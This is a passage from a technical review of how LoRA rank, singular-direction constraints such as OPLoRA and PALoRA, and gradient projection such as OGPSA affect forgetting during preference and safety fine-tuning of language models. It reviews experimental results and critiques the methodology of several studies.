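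### Changing the rank

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters of ranks 4 to 128 on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The training used rewards for correct answers to math problems, not human preferences. In all three families, a higher rank led to a larger KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

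The extra movement brought little benefit. Without a KL penalty, increasing the rank from 4 to 128 raised Qwen's accuracy on grade-school problems from 76.0% to 77.6% and Gemma's from 48.2% to 52.3%, while Llama's stayed at about 68%.

To explain the link between rank and divergence, they derived a bound for a network with a single layer. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\mu\,e^{\mu},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\|+\|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big).$$

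Here $r$ is the rank, $k$ is the size of the input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's starting matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes to them. The double bars denote the size of a matrix. The bound grows with the square root of the rank and with the size of the changes. With the same starting matrices, rank 4 has the same bound as rank 64 if its changes are four times as large. A low rank therefore limits drift only if something else, such as the learning rate or the length of training, limits the size of the changes. The proof also assumes that both matrices start with random values, whereas $B$ normally starts at zero.

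Rottman and colleagues then compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma. The divergence was at least ten times smaller with LoRA, with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the reward fell to zero under full fine-tuning but stayed just below 4 under LoRA. With the penalty, full fine-tuning reached a reward of about 3.

This is only weak evidence that a low rank keeps training stable, because they kept the learning rate fixed. A rate that suits LoRA would be about ten times too high for full fine-tuning, and that alone could cause such a collapse. They also ran each experiment only once, for 300 steps, and describe the results as preliminary.

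Thede and colleagues used their CapTrack tests to see whether a lower LoRA rank could reduce forgetting without reducing learning. They trained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on legal data at several ranks. Models trained at lower ranks kept more of their general abilities but learned less about law. Merging, which mixes a trained model's weights with the original ones, led to the same tradeoff. Models with more of the original weights mixed in kept more of their general abilities but less of what they had learned about law.

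These tests covered only models trained with SFT, because those forgot the most, so the results can't show whether a low rank would reduce the much smaller losses from DPO. The tradeoff could also be milder for preferences, if they take less capacity to learn than law does.

### How much a preference dataset can teach

Thinking Machines argues that a low rank restricts learning only when the training data contains more information than the adapter can store. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B have 3 million parameters in total, enough to store about 6 million bits.

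In reinforcement learning with one reward per answer, each answer provides about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, which easily fits in a rank-1 adapter. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on such problems when each method used its best learning rate.

The same calculation works for preferences. Judging which of two answers is better gives at most one bit, so 60,000 preference pairs contain at most 60,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter could store a hundred times as much.

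A model trained with DPO can learn more than the judgements, because other models often wrote the answers and their text may teach it new wording or facts. If each pair contains 400 tokens, and each token carries about one bit, which is typical for text that a language model is learning from, the dataset contains 24 million bits. That is more than the rank-1 adapter could store, but a rank-8 adapter has room for 48 million bits, so it could in principle memorize every answer.

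An adapter with enough capacity can still train inefficiently. Thinking Machines found that LoRA handled large batches (many examples per step) less well than full fine-tuning did, and that raising the rank did not help. Adapters in the attention layers alone also learned more slowly than adapters in the feed-forward layers with about the same number of parameters. Slower learning may therefore be a drawback of the attention-only adapters that seemed to protect facts in RLHF, although those matched full fine-tuning on win rate.

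If a small adapter can learn everything in the preference data, it can also learn the parts developers don't want. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated annotators who favored answers signed with certain kinds of names. In one test, a model that had used the different kinds equally often gave the favored kind a probability of 0.96 after training. Every model they trained with DPO picked up the annotators' biases, including an 8-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. The bias was part of the training signal, so there was no reason to expect a limit on rank to exclude it.

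Very small updates can also harm abilities unrelated to the preference data. In an extreme case, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used 549 preference pairs to train rank-8 adapters in the attention matrices of eight of a Qwen model's 32 layers, or 0.034% of its parameters. The model still lost ability on some tasks, even though the training included an extra term that kept the preferred answers likely. Leaving the feed-forward layers alone may reduce the damage, but evidently doesn't always prevent it.

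There is a theoretical case for low ranks all the same. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which full fine-tuning damages the old abilities by at least some amount $C$. With LoRA, the minimum damage is about

$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{rank}(\Theta_{\mathrm{base}})},$$

where $\Delta$ is the mismatch between the adapter's rank and the rank that the new task needs, and the denominator is the rank of the old abilities. If the old abilities have rank 500 and the adapter has ten ranks too many, the minimum is 2% of $C$. LoRA should thus work best when the new task is simple and the old abilities are complex, which seems a fair description of safety training. But this is only a minimum. It doesn't rule out much greater damage from an adapter whose few directions happen to be badly placed.

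### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can place its few directions badly, according to Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They compared weight matrices before and after training using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The parts with the largest singular values influence the layer's output most.

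Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions, while LoRA often added new ones with large singular values. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction in the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. A new direction can be unlike each of the old ones even though together they span the whole space. For example, a direction that mixes 4096 old directions equally has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each of them.

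LoRA versions of Llama 2 7B had intruder dimensions at ranks as high as 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions. At rank 2048, LoRA's matrices looked much like those of full fine-tuning. So LoRA does not simply make a smaller version of the change that full fine-tuning would make.

They also trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on classification tasks. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both were equally accurate on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA introduced many intruder dimensions and forgot more. Across these runs, the number of intruder dimensions was strongly correlated with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but not with accuracy on the new task.

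To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 version of Llama 2 trained on mathematics, shrinking these directions to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar size made forgetting worse. Much of the damage was therefore interference, because the new task did not require it. Similarly, Palit's group restored old facts in OLMo 2 by removing the strongest direction of the update.

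Intruder dimensions may matter more when developers train in several stages. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before training the next. Each adapter added new intruder dimensions, and the model lost performance on earlier tasks faster than it did with full fine-tuning. The loss was fastest at the lowest ranks.

A developer who merges an SFT adapter and then trains a new one on preferences follows the same procedure with fewer stages. Continuing to train the SFT adapter, as *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* did, might be safer, though the model still lost some ability in that setup. RoBERTa's classification tasks are very different from preference training, so this is a risk to check for, not an established drawback of LoRA in DPO.

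### Collapse at high rank

Although low ranks can do damage, training can fail altogether at high ranks. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the pretrained version of Qwen 3 8B on difficult math problems, rewarding correct answers. They skipped SFT and used no KL penalty.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
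| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Rank 1 did best, which fits the argument that such training needs little capacity. The collapse above rank 64 is harder to explain. Too much freedom can't be the whole cause, because full fine-tuning has far more and reached 77.3%. Doubling the batch size did not help. Rank 64 then fell to 8.7% as well, and a second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same result.

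The abstract of *Structure Over Scale* for the machine learning conference ICML attributes the collapse to degenerate solutions that high-rank adapters make available. The full paper is rightly more cautious. Kazakov and Javat calculated how many directions each update effectively used. The failed rank-256 update used about 18, the working rank-64 update about 14, and the rank-8 update about 5. The failed update used few of the directions available to it, but more than the updates that worked, so its narrowness alone does not explain the failure.

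They also tested two adapters that impose a different structure on the update. In one run, both reached 84.0%, well above full fine-tuning. Over three runs, they averaged 74.4% and 75.1%, compared with 73.2% for full fine-tuning, but results for the same method varied between runs by far more than these differences. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that such adapters consistently do better.

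Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each rank and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same pretrained model. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for every rank and acknowledge that tuning it could change which ranks collapse. The collapse therefore probably depends on the training setup rather than on high rank alone. Ordinary preference training may be less prone to collapse because it starts from an SFT model and stays closer to that model, and because DPO gets a signal from every pair. Still, raising the rank won't necessarily bring a model closer to full fine-tuning.

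### Comparing methods at equal preference score

Suppose full fine-tuning raises a model's win rate to 60% and lowers its score on a factual recall test by three points, while LoRA raises the win rate to 55% and lowers the score by one point. LoRA's smaller loss may only reflect its lower win rate, because full fine-tuning might also have lost just one point if the developer had stopped it at 55%. In that case, the low rank would not have protected factual recall, and a shorter run of full fine-tuning would have given the same result.

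Researchers can tell these cases apart by training with each method at several learning rates, saving the model at regular intervals, and plotting preference score against retained ability. They can then compare the methods at the same score. Liu and colleagues did this for supervised training, and it reversed the usual conclusion about LoRA. In preference training, the score should come from prompts and judges not used in training, because a model can learn to score higher on its own reward model without giving better answers.

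Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer found that win rates rose along with reply length during much of training, so one model may score well because it writes more and another because it follows instructions better. Longer replies will also contain more claims that could be wrong. A fair comparison should match reply length as well as score, or at least report it.

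Full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate is the right baseline for any restricted update. A method that deliberately chooses its update directions should also do better than LoRA, which learns them during training.

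## Do updates avoid the dominant directions of the weights, and does forcing them to help?

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but training determines which ones. Several newer methods keep updates away from the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, on the theory that pretrained knowledge is concentrated there. These methods can help preference training only if ordinary updates disturb those directions and that disturbance is harmful.

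### Dominant directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD), which Shuttleworth and colleagues used to find intruder dimensions, splits a weight matrix into a sum of components, each with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, called its singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 8, 4 and 1. It turns an input of length 1 along $v_1$ into an output of length 8 along $u_1$, but an input of length 1 along $v_3$ into an output of length 1 along $u_3$. The first two components account for 80/81 of the sum of the squared singular values, so a matrix built from only those two would be close to the original.

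The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values. *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2026) argues that singular values fall off quickly in language models, so a layer's essential knowledge must sit in a few dominant directions. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park) finds that fine-tuning can reuse the dominant parts of a matrix, while the minor parts are more task-specific and need more adaptation.

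The strongest directions in the weights do not necessarily store the model's knowledge. They might carry something that nearly every sentence shares, such as basic grammar, while a rarely needed fact might depend on a weak direction that few inputs use.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared publicly released models before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81% unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter version. KTO, ORPO and SimPO, three relatives of DPO, left 77% to 96% unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 69% to 86%.

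An update that changes few weights can still have a high rank. A 4096-by-4096 identity matrix has only 4096 nonzero entries out of 16.8 million, yet it has the highest possible rank, 4096. The DPO update to the smaller Tulu had 99.8% of the maximum rank on average. Rank counts every direction equally, however little the weights move along it, so a high rank doesn't conflict with the finding that small adapters can learn as much.

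Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run while allowing changes only to the weights that the first run had changed. The two finished models matched on 94% of their weights, and on all of them at a tolerance of 0.0001. The restricted model averaged slightly higher on five reasoning tests (41.9% against 40.3%). So the restriction didn't reduce learning, but because it produced almost the same model, it would also have kept almost all of the side effects.

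The training data mattered more than the algorithm. DPO on answers unlike what the model would write left only about 7% of weights unchanged, while SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged. In a GRPO test, removing both the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each step, made almost no difference.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding, as *The Path Not Taken* explains (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhu group that studied calibration). Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only about three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a smaller change may vanish when the model is saved. Near 0.0001, the steps are more than a hundred times finer, so a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses real changes to small weights.

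Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the size of each weight, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. The difference between the two kinds of training is real, but weights often count as unchanged because their updates were too small to store.

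### How far the dominant directions move

*The Path Not Taken* mostly studies reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It compares weight matrices before and after training in three ways:

- **Rotation.** Take the space spanned by the $k$ strongest directions before training and the same space afterwards, and find the angles between them. An angle of 0° means no change, and 90° means that training has replaced a direction completely.
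- **Spectral drift.** Divide the overall change in the singular values by their original size, $\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|/\|\sigma(W_0)\|$, where $W_0$ and $W_+$ are the matrices before and after training.
- **Overlap with principal weights.** Rebuild the matrix from its $k$ strongest routes alone and mark the largest entries as principal weights. Then compare the share of visible changes that land on them with the share expected by chance.

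Reinforcement learning barely rotated the dominant directions of the weights and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT changed both much more. This was also true when the two methods started from the same base model and reached similar mathematics scores.

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen3 8B and added on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model gives feedback on every token. The rotation figures come from one representative layer.

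| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift, order of magnitude | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Stored weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Visible changes that fall on the smallest 30% of weights | 32% | 54% | 73% |

The spectrum drifts much more after SFT than after reinforcement learning, but still by only about a thousandth of its size. The two methods differ more in how much rotation they cause.

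There is much less direct evidence for preference data. Zhu and colleagues examined two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, and found the same small rotations and nearly unchanged singular values. Meta had already trained the starting model on preferences, so these results don't show what a first round of preference training does.

| Finding | Preference data | Checkable rewards |
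|---|---|---|
| Most stored weights stay the same | Yes, unless the data is unfamiliar | Yes |
| The update has nearly full rank | Yes, with DPO and KTO | Yes |
| Dominant directions barely rotate | Yes, in two models | Yes, in many models |
| Training works with principal weights frozen | Not tested | Yes, in a 1.5B model |

### The three-gate explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". The first limits how far the model's behavior moves in one step. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers and the update shifts probability among them, which keeps the KL divergence of each step small even without an explicit penalty. If the divergence is at most $K$, the weight change is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature along the update. Curvature measures how sharply the model's output responds to a change in the weights.

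The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights. A standard theorem limits the rotation of the $k$ strongest directions:

$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

If the gap between the two singular values is 0.5 and the update has size 0.05, the sine of the rotation angle is at most 0.1, so the rotation is under 6°. The paper adds that limited steps tend to follow directions of low curvature, which it assumes lie away from the dominant ones. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the update look sparse.

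The first gate applies less well to DPO because standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers that may come from other models. This matches the finding that DPO's updates become dense on unfamiliar data.

The theorem in the second gate shows that small updates rotate the dominant directions only slightly. It doesn't show that updates avoid those directions, because a small enough update barely changes them, whichever way the update points.

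The overlap between changed weights and principal weights comes closer to testing avoidance. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance. But the measure counts only changes that survive rounding, and principal weights tend to be large, so they need larger changes to survive. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, the overlap fell further, an effect rounding would also produce. In Shen's reinforcement learning run, nearly three quarters of the changes that survived rounding were in the smallest 30% of weights.

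Zhu and colleagues also rotated some of a model's layers without changing its outputs. Training then changed different positions in those layers, which they take as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But the rotation moves the gradients to new positions along with the weights, so we would expect this result whether or not training avoids dominant directions.

In a more informative experiment, they froze the weights that were principal and not small in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, leaving about 70% of the parameters trainable. Training followed nearly the same course as full training and reached similar accuracy. When they trained only the principal weights, learning was slower and accuracy was worse. So reinforcement learning can work without changing the frozen weights. But the model's KL divergence from its starting point also grew along nearly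 the same curve as in full training, so freezing those weights didn't make its behavior change less.

### Successive rounds of training

In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) studied what happens when developers train a model in several rounds, using 12 chains of released models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most chains went through SFT and then reinforcement learning or DPO. They expressed each update $\Delta W$ in terms of the pretrained matrix's output and input directions, which are the columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$, as $P=U_0^{\top}\,\Delta W\,V_0$.

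The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing connections between input and output directions. The other entries connect an input direction to a different output direction. The rest of the update, which exists only when the matrix isn't square, uses directions that the original layer didn't use.

SFT made up nearly all of the total change. The update from later training was 0.4% to 17% the size of the combined update, and its small size alone could explain why it rotates the dominant directions so little.

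The later step was also nearly at right angles to the SFT step. Random updates in so many dimensions would also be nearly at right angles, so Qi and colleagues compared the angles with those expected by chance. Six of 12 later steps slightly reversed the SFT change, three slightly reinforced it, and three did not differ from chance. A small reversal could help explain why DPO after SFT restored some lost abilities in the CapTrack tests, though Qi and colleagues did not test this.

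They found no clear geometric distinction between SFT and reinforcement learning. In one controlled comparison, training the same base model separately with each method produced updates nearly identical in direction and size. The data and the amount of training may therefore explain much of the difference that Zhu and colleagues attribute to the method.

To find out which part of an update matters, Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 steps that had improved the score by at least a point, the edited model stayed within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception, a small model that had learned from a much larger one, lost 20.3 points and often kept reconsidering its answer without finishing.

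In most models the diagonal part was so small that removing a random part of the same size also did little harm. More importantly, an update that leaves route strengths unchanged doesn't necessarily avoid the dominant directions, because it can still reconnect two dominant routes. The tests were all in mathematics, so they can't show which part of a DPO update carries what the model learned about preferences.

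### OPLoRA's two-sided projection

OPLoRA keeps a LoRA update away from the $k$ strongest directions by projecting it on both sides:

$$\Delta W=P_L\,BA\,P_R,\qquad P_L=I-U_kU_k^{\top},\qquad P_R=I-V_kV_k^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest output and input directions. The projection $P_R$ first removes the part of the input that lies along the protected input directions, $BA$ is the ordinary adapter, and $P_L$ removes anything the adapter would write along the protected output directions. Training therefore leaves the mapping between protected directions unchanged, with $W'v_i=\sigma_iu_i$ and $W'^{\top}u_i=\sigma_iv_i$ for every $i\le k$. The left projection alone would not be enough, because an input along $v_i$ could still produce a new output outside the protected output directions.

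The guarantee covers only the protected routes. The layer's behavior on real text can still change, because most inputs lie partly along unprotected directions and the update can change how the layer responds to that part. The update could also create a new route stronger than the protected ones, so the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting could still appear.

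Xiong and Xie trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on commonsense questions, mathematics or code, then tested what the models had learned and retained. All training was supervised. The table compares ordinary LoRA with OPLoRA at $k=128$, using the average across the tests in each group.

| Training | Model | Learned, LoRA | Learned, OPLoRA | Retained, LoRA | Retained, OPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
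| Commonsense | Llama 2 | 66.9% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Commonsense | Qwen 2.5 | 68.4% | 68.6% | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Mathematics | Llama 2 | 25.2% | 28.1% | 49.6% | 51.7% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Code | Llama 2 | 34.0% | 35.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Code | Qwen 2.5 | 74.3% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

OPLoRA did better in every row, so its higher retention didn't come from learning less. But its advantage in retention was under one point in five of the six rows. The tables don't include the models' scores before training, so we can't tell how much forgetting there was to prevent. All methods used the same learning rate within each subject, and Liu and colleagues showed earlier that the learning rate can reverse such a comparison.

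After commonsense training, Llama's retention scores on all three tests were identical to the last digit for OPLoRA at $k=16$ and LoRA. This may be a copying error.

We might expect small gains because the constraint rules out few dimensions. In a matrix with 4096 rows and columns, protecting 128 directions on each side leaves $3968^2$ of the $4096^2$ dimensions free, or 94%. A random update would have about 94% of its squared size in those dimensions, so the projection can make a large difference only if training concentrates updates in the protected directions.

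*Dynamic BB-OPLoRA* (2026) relaxes the rule on the grounds that rigid protection can limit learning. It fully protects a core of the strongest directions and allows limited changes in a border around it. A budget, adjusted during training according to the gradients, controls how much the border can change. The paper reports a better balance of learning and retention than LoRA or OPLoRA on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. In most of the original tests, OPLoRA learned slightly more mathematics and code with 16 protected directions than with 128, which may be a sign that rigid protection limits learning.

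### Starting in a safer subspace

A simpler approach is to start the adapter in chosen directions and then train it as usual. MiLoRA starts in the weakest directions of the weight matrix. LoRA-Null starts in directions that are inactive when the model processes representative text. PiSSA instead starts in the weight matrix's dominant directions, which is meant to speed up learning.

In Xiong and Xie's commonsense experiments, neither of the two protective initializations, LoRA-Null and MiLoRA, did better overall than ordinary LoRA. Qwen scored 58.6% on a programming test after LoRA, 19.8% after LoRA-Null and 2.6% after MiLoRA. Its reading comprehension was nearly the same after all three, so the low programming scores may reflect a change in how the model writes its answers more than a general loss of ability.

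Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *SDC-LoRA* that adapters that start in minor directions gradually shift toward the dominant ones during training, so a safe start isn't enough. Their method, SDC-LoRA, shrinks the gradient along the dominant directions throughout training and leaves the rest unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced forgetting on MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag while matching or improving scores in mathematics and code. These models also learned from supervised data, where rotation seems to be larger, so the same drift may not occur in preference training.

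Forcing updates into the dominant directions seems risky. Zhu and colleagues found no clear gain from PiSSA over LoRA in reinforcement learning, and training often collapsed at high learning rates. When Xiong and Xie used PiSSA to train Llama 2 on commonsense tasks, it scored 28% on HellaSwag, where random guessing gets 25%. But PiSSA beat LoRA when the same model was trained on mathematics, so its failures may be due as much to the learning rate as to the directions.

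### Is the knowledge in the dominant directions?

If abilities also depend on weak directions, protecting only the strong ones will leave much of what those abilities need unprotected. Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PALoRA* by teaching Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B up to 1,000 unfamiliar trivia facts and checking whether the models could still reason.

They first looked for the directions that matter for a skill. For mathematics, they trained the model on grade-school problems, changing only the strength of each route by multiplying each $\sigma_i$ by a learned factor $z_i$. They selected the 64 routes in each matrix whose factors moved furthest from 1. Then they taught the model the new facts with LoRA and penalized updates along those routes' output directions $u_i$ by adding $\lambda\sum_i\|(BA)^{\top}u_i\|^2$ to the loss.

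The selected routes were spread across the whole spectrum, and only about 2% were among the 64 strongest. Bilgin and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing which 64 directions to protect while Llama learned 1,000 facts.

| Protected directions | New facts recalled | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the skill | 60.5% | 80.1% |
| Strongest | 57.4% | 77.6% |
| Random | 61.3% | 72.6% |

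Protecting random directions worked no better than ordinary LoRA (72.3%). Protecting the dominant directions raised the score by about five points, so they matter more than most, even though few of them were on the skill-based list. The paper's conclusion that skills are spread across the spectrum is compatible with a weaker version of the original hypothesis.

Protecting directions selected by skill or by strength clearly beat protecting random ones. The advantage of skill-based selection over the strongest directions is less certain. It is only 2.5 points, and in a separate test, skill-based selection with 32 or 128 directions scored about 78%, close to the result for the 64 strongest.

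Bilgin and colleagues also prove that the routes important to a skill can't all be among the $k$ strongest. But the proof assumes that the inputs relevant to the skill barely overlap with the $k$ strongest input directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

They also compared the complete PALoRA method with others. These are the results after 1,000 facts. CorDA, like LoRA-Null, uses data to choose its directions.

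| Method | Llama, facts | Llama, mathematics | Mistral, facts | Mistral, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 78.5% | | 44.2% |
| LoRA | 61.7% | 72.3% | 63.9% | 39.3% |
| OPLoRA | 62.3% | 76.7% | 52.7% | 40.1% |
| CorDA | 62.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% | 24.0% |
| PALoRA | 62.6% | 81.1% | 64.5% | 44.6% |

On Llama, OPLoRA prevented more than two thirds of the loss that LoRA caused, without reducing learning. On Mistral, it prevented less than a fifth of the loss and reduced learning by 11 points. How well protecting dominant directions works can therefore depend on the model.

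PALoRA's lead is probably exaggerated. Its final model keeps the learned factors $z_i$, and training them had already raised Llama's mathematics score from 78.5% to 83.9%. The other methods apparently didn't get this extra training, since OPLoRA's recall on Llama is the same whichever skill is protected.

These studies mostly tried to preserve reasoning, reading and coding abilities. Only a few of the tests, such as MMLU, depend heavily on factual knowledge, and even those measure more than recall. A model may store a rare fact quite differently from a skill it uses on every mathematics problem, so the PALoRA results don't show where facts are stored.

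### What a constraint could add to preference training

Preventing updates along the dominant directions of the weights would probably change little in ordinary DPO on familiar data. The update is small, and the dominant directions had hardly moved in the two preference-trained models that Zhu and colleagues examined. For the same reason, the constraint should not reduce learning much.

Constraining the updates might make the most difference when the preference pairs come from other models and the developer skips SFT on similar answers, because DPO's updates are then as dense as those of SFT. Dense updates don't necessarily disturb the dominant directions, though. Constraining the SFT stage might also make a difference, because that stage produces most of the total weight change and seemed to do most of the damage in the experiments on factual recall.

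Checking this before training with a constraint would be cheap. Xiong and Xie define a measure, $\rho_k$, for the share of an update's squared size that lies along the $k$ strongest output directions:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\|U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|^2}.$$

In a matrix with 4096 rows, a random update would have $\rho_{128}$ of about 3%. A developer could calculate $\rho_{128}$ for a finished DPO model, using weights stored precisely enough to avoid the rounding problem. A value well above 3% would mean that training favors the dominant directions and that a projection could remove that part of the update. If the value is 3% or lower and the model has still lost some ability, the damage probably came through other directions, which OPLoRA would not constrain.

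## What happens when preference updates are projected away from existing skills?

OPLoRA uses only the model's weights to choose which directions to protect. A developer can instead use examples of a skill to measure which directions the skill depends on, and keep preference updates out of those directions. Researchers have tried this mostly in safety training, where the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal.

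### Removing a skill's gradient

Sun and colleagues call their method Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). Let $L_i$ be the model's loss on some examples of skill $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of that loss. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ alters the loss by about $g_i^{\top}\Delta\theta$, so a small change at right angles to $g_i$ leaves it nearly the same. The method has four steps:

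1. **Compute a reference gradient for each skill.** For truthfulness, Sun and colleagues used 200 examples from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. For helpfulness, they used 200 from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.
2. **Build an orthonormal basis.** Divide the first gradient by its length to get $u_1$. Subtract from the second gradient its part along $u_1$, then divide what remains by its length to get $u_2$.
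3. **Subtract.** Replace each safety gradient $g$ with $\tilde g=g-\sum_j(u_j^{\top}g)\,u_j$, and take the training step with $\tilde g$.
4. **Refresh.** Recompute the basis every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT, because the reference gradients change as the weights do.

Suppose again that the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the protected direction is $(1,0)$, so that $(0,4)$ remains. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the full step would lower the safety loss by about $\eta(3^2+4^2)=25\eta$. The projected step lowers it by about $16\eta$, 64% as much. In general, projection keeps a share $1-\cos^2\varphi$ of the first-order progress, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the protected subspace (here $\cos\varphi=3/5$). With a cosine of 0.1, the step would keep 99% of its progress, but the projection would also remove little of the gradient. Sun and colleagues prove that no other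 direction satisfying the constraints lowers the safety loss faster.

With two skills, the method protects only two directions in a model with more than seven billion weights. As with OPLoRA, the projection can matter only if the updates overlap with the protected directions far more than they would by chance. Sun and colleagues don't report the overlap and leave such measurements to future work.

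### Results in safety training

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini wrote refusals, which served as the SFT targets and as the preferred answers in DPO. The rejected answers were the most unsafe ones in the original data.

The table shows results for Llama after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject measures how well a model resists two kinds of jailbreak, the WildChat column gives the share of toxic requests it refused, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check. The "general data" run added 10,000 UltraFeedback examples.

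| Llama 3.1 8B | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.28 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| With LoRA | 99.9 | 80.8 | 0.07 | 61.2 | 16.8 |
| Merged with original weights | 83.3 | 36.0 | 1.04 | 70.2 | 62.1 |
| With general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 4.05 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.28 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

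Projection restored more than half of the lost instruction following and raised the SimpleQA score above its starting point. It also reduced what the model learned about safety, most clearly on WildChat. Adding general data gave the highest SimpleQA score, but the model then refused toxic requests hardly more often than before training.

The LoRA model did worst on every general test in the table and refused more toxic requests than any other model. Some loss of general ability is unsurprising, because limiting an update to a low rank doesn't keep it from affecting existing skills. But the comparison is also unfair to LoRA, because Sun and colleagues trained the adapters at a learning rate 100 times that of full fine-tuning, while earlier studies put the best ratio at about ten. We might expect both results after training that went too far.

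The Qwen results are the best evidence for projection. After DPO alone, the model scored 63.6 on StrongReject, and its SimpleQA score had fallen from 3.33 to 1.57. With projection, it scored 72.6 on StrongReject and 3.35 on SimpleQA, and the other three safety scores rose too. The better recall therefore didn't come from learning less about safety. Ordinary DPO had barely changed the MMLU and IFEval scores, so projection had little to protect on those tests.

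Sun and colleagues also varied how often they refreshed the basis during Qwen's DPO run.

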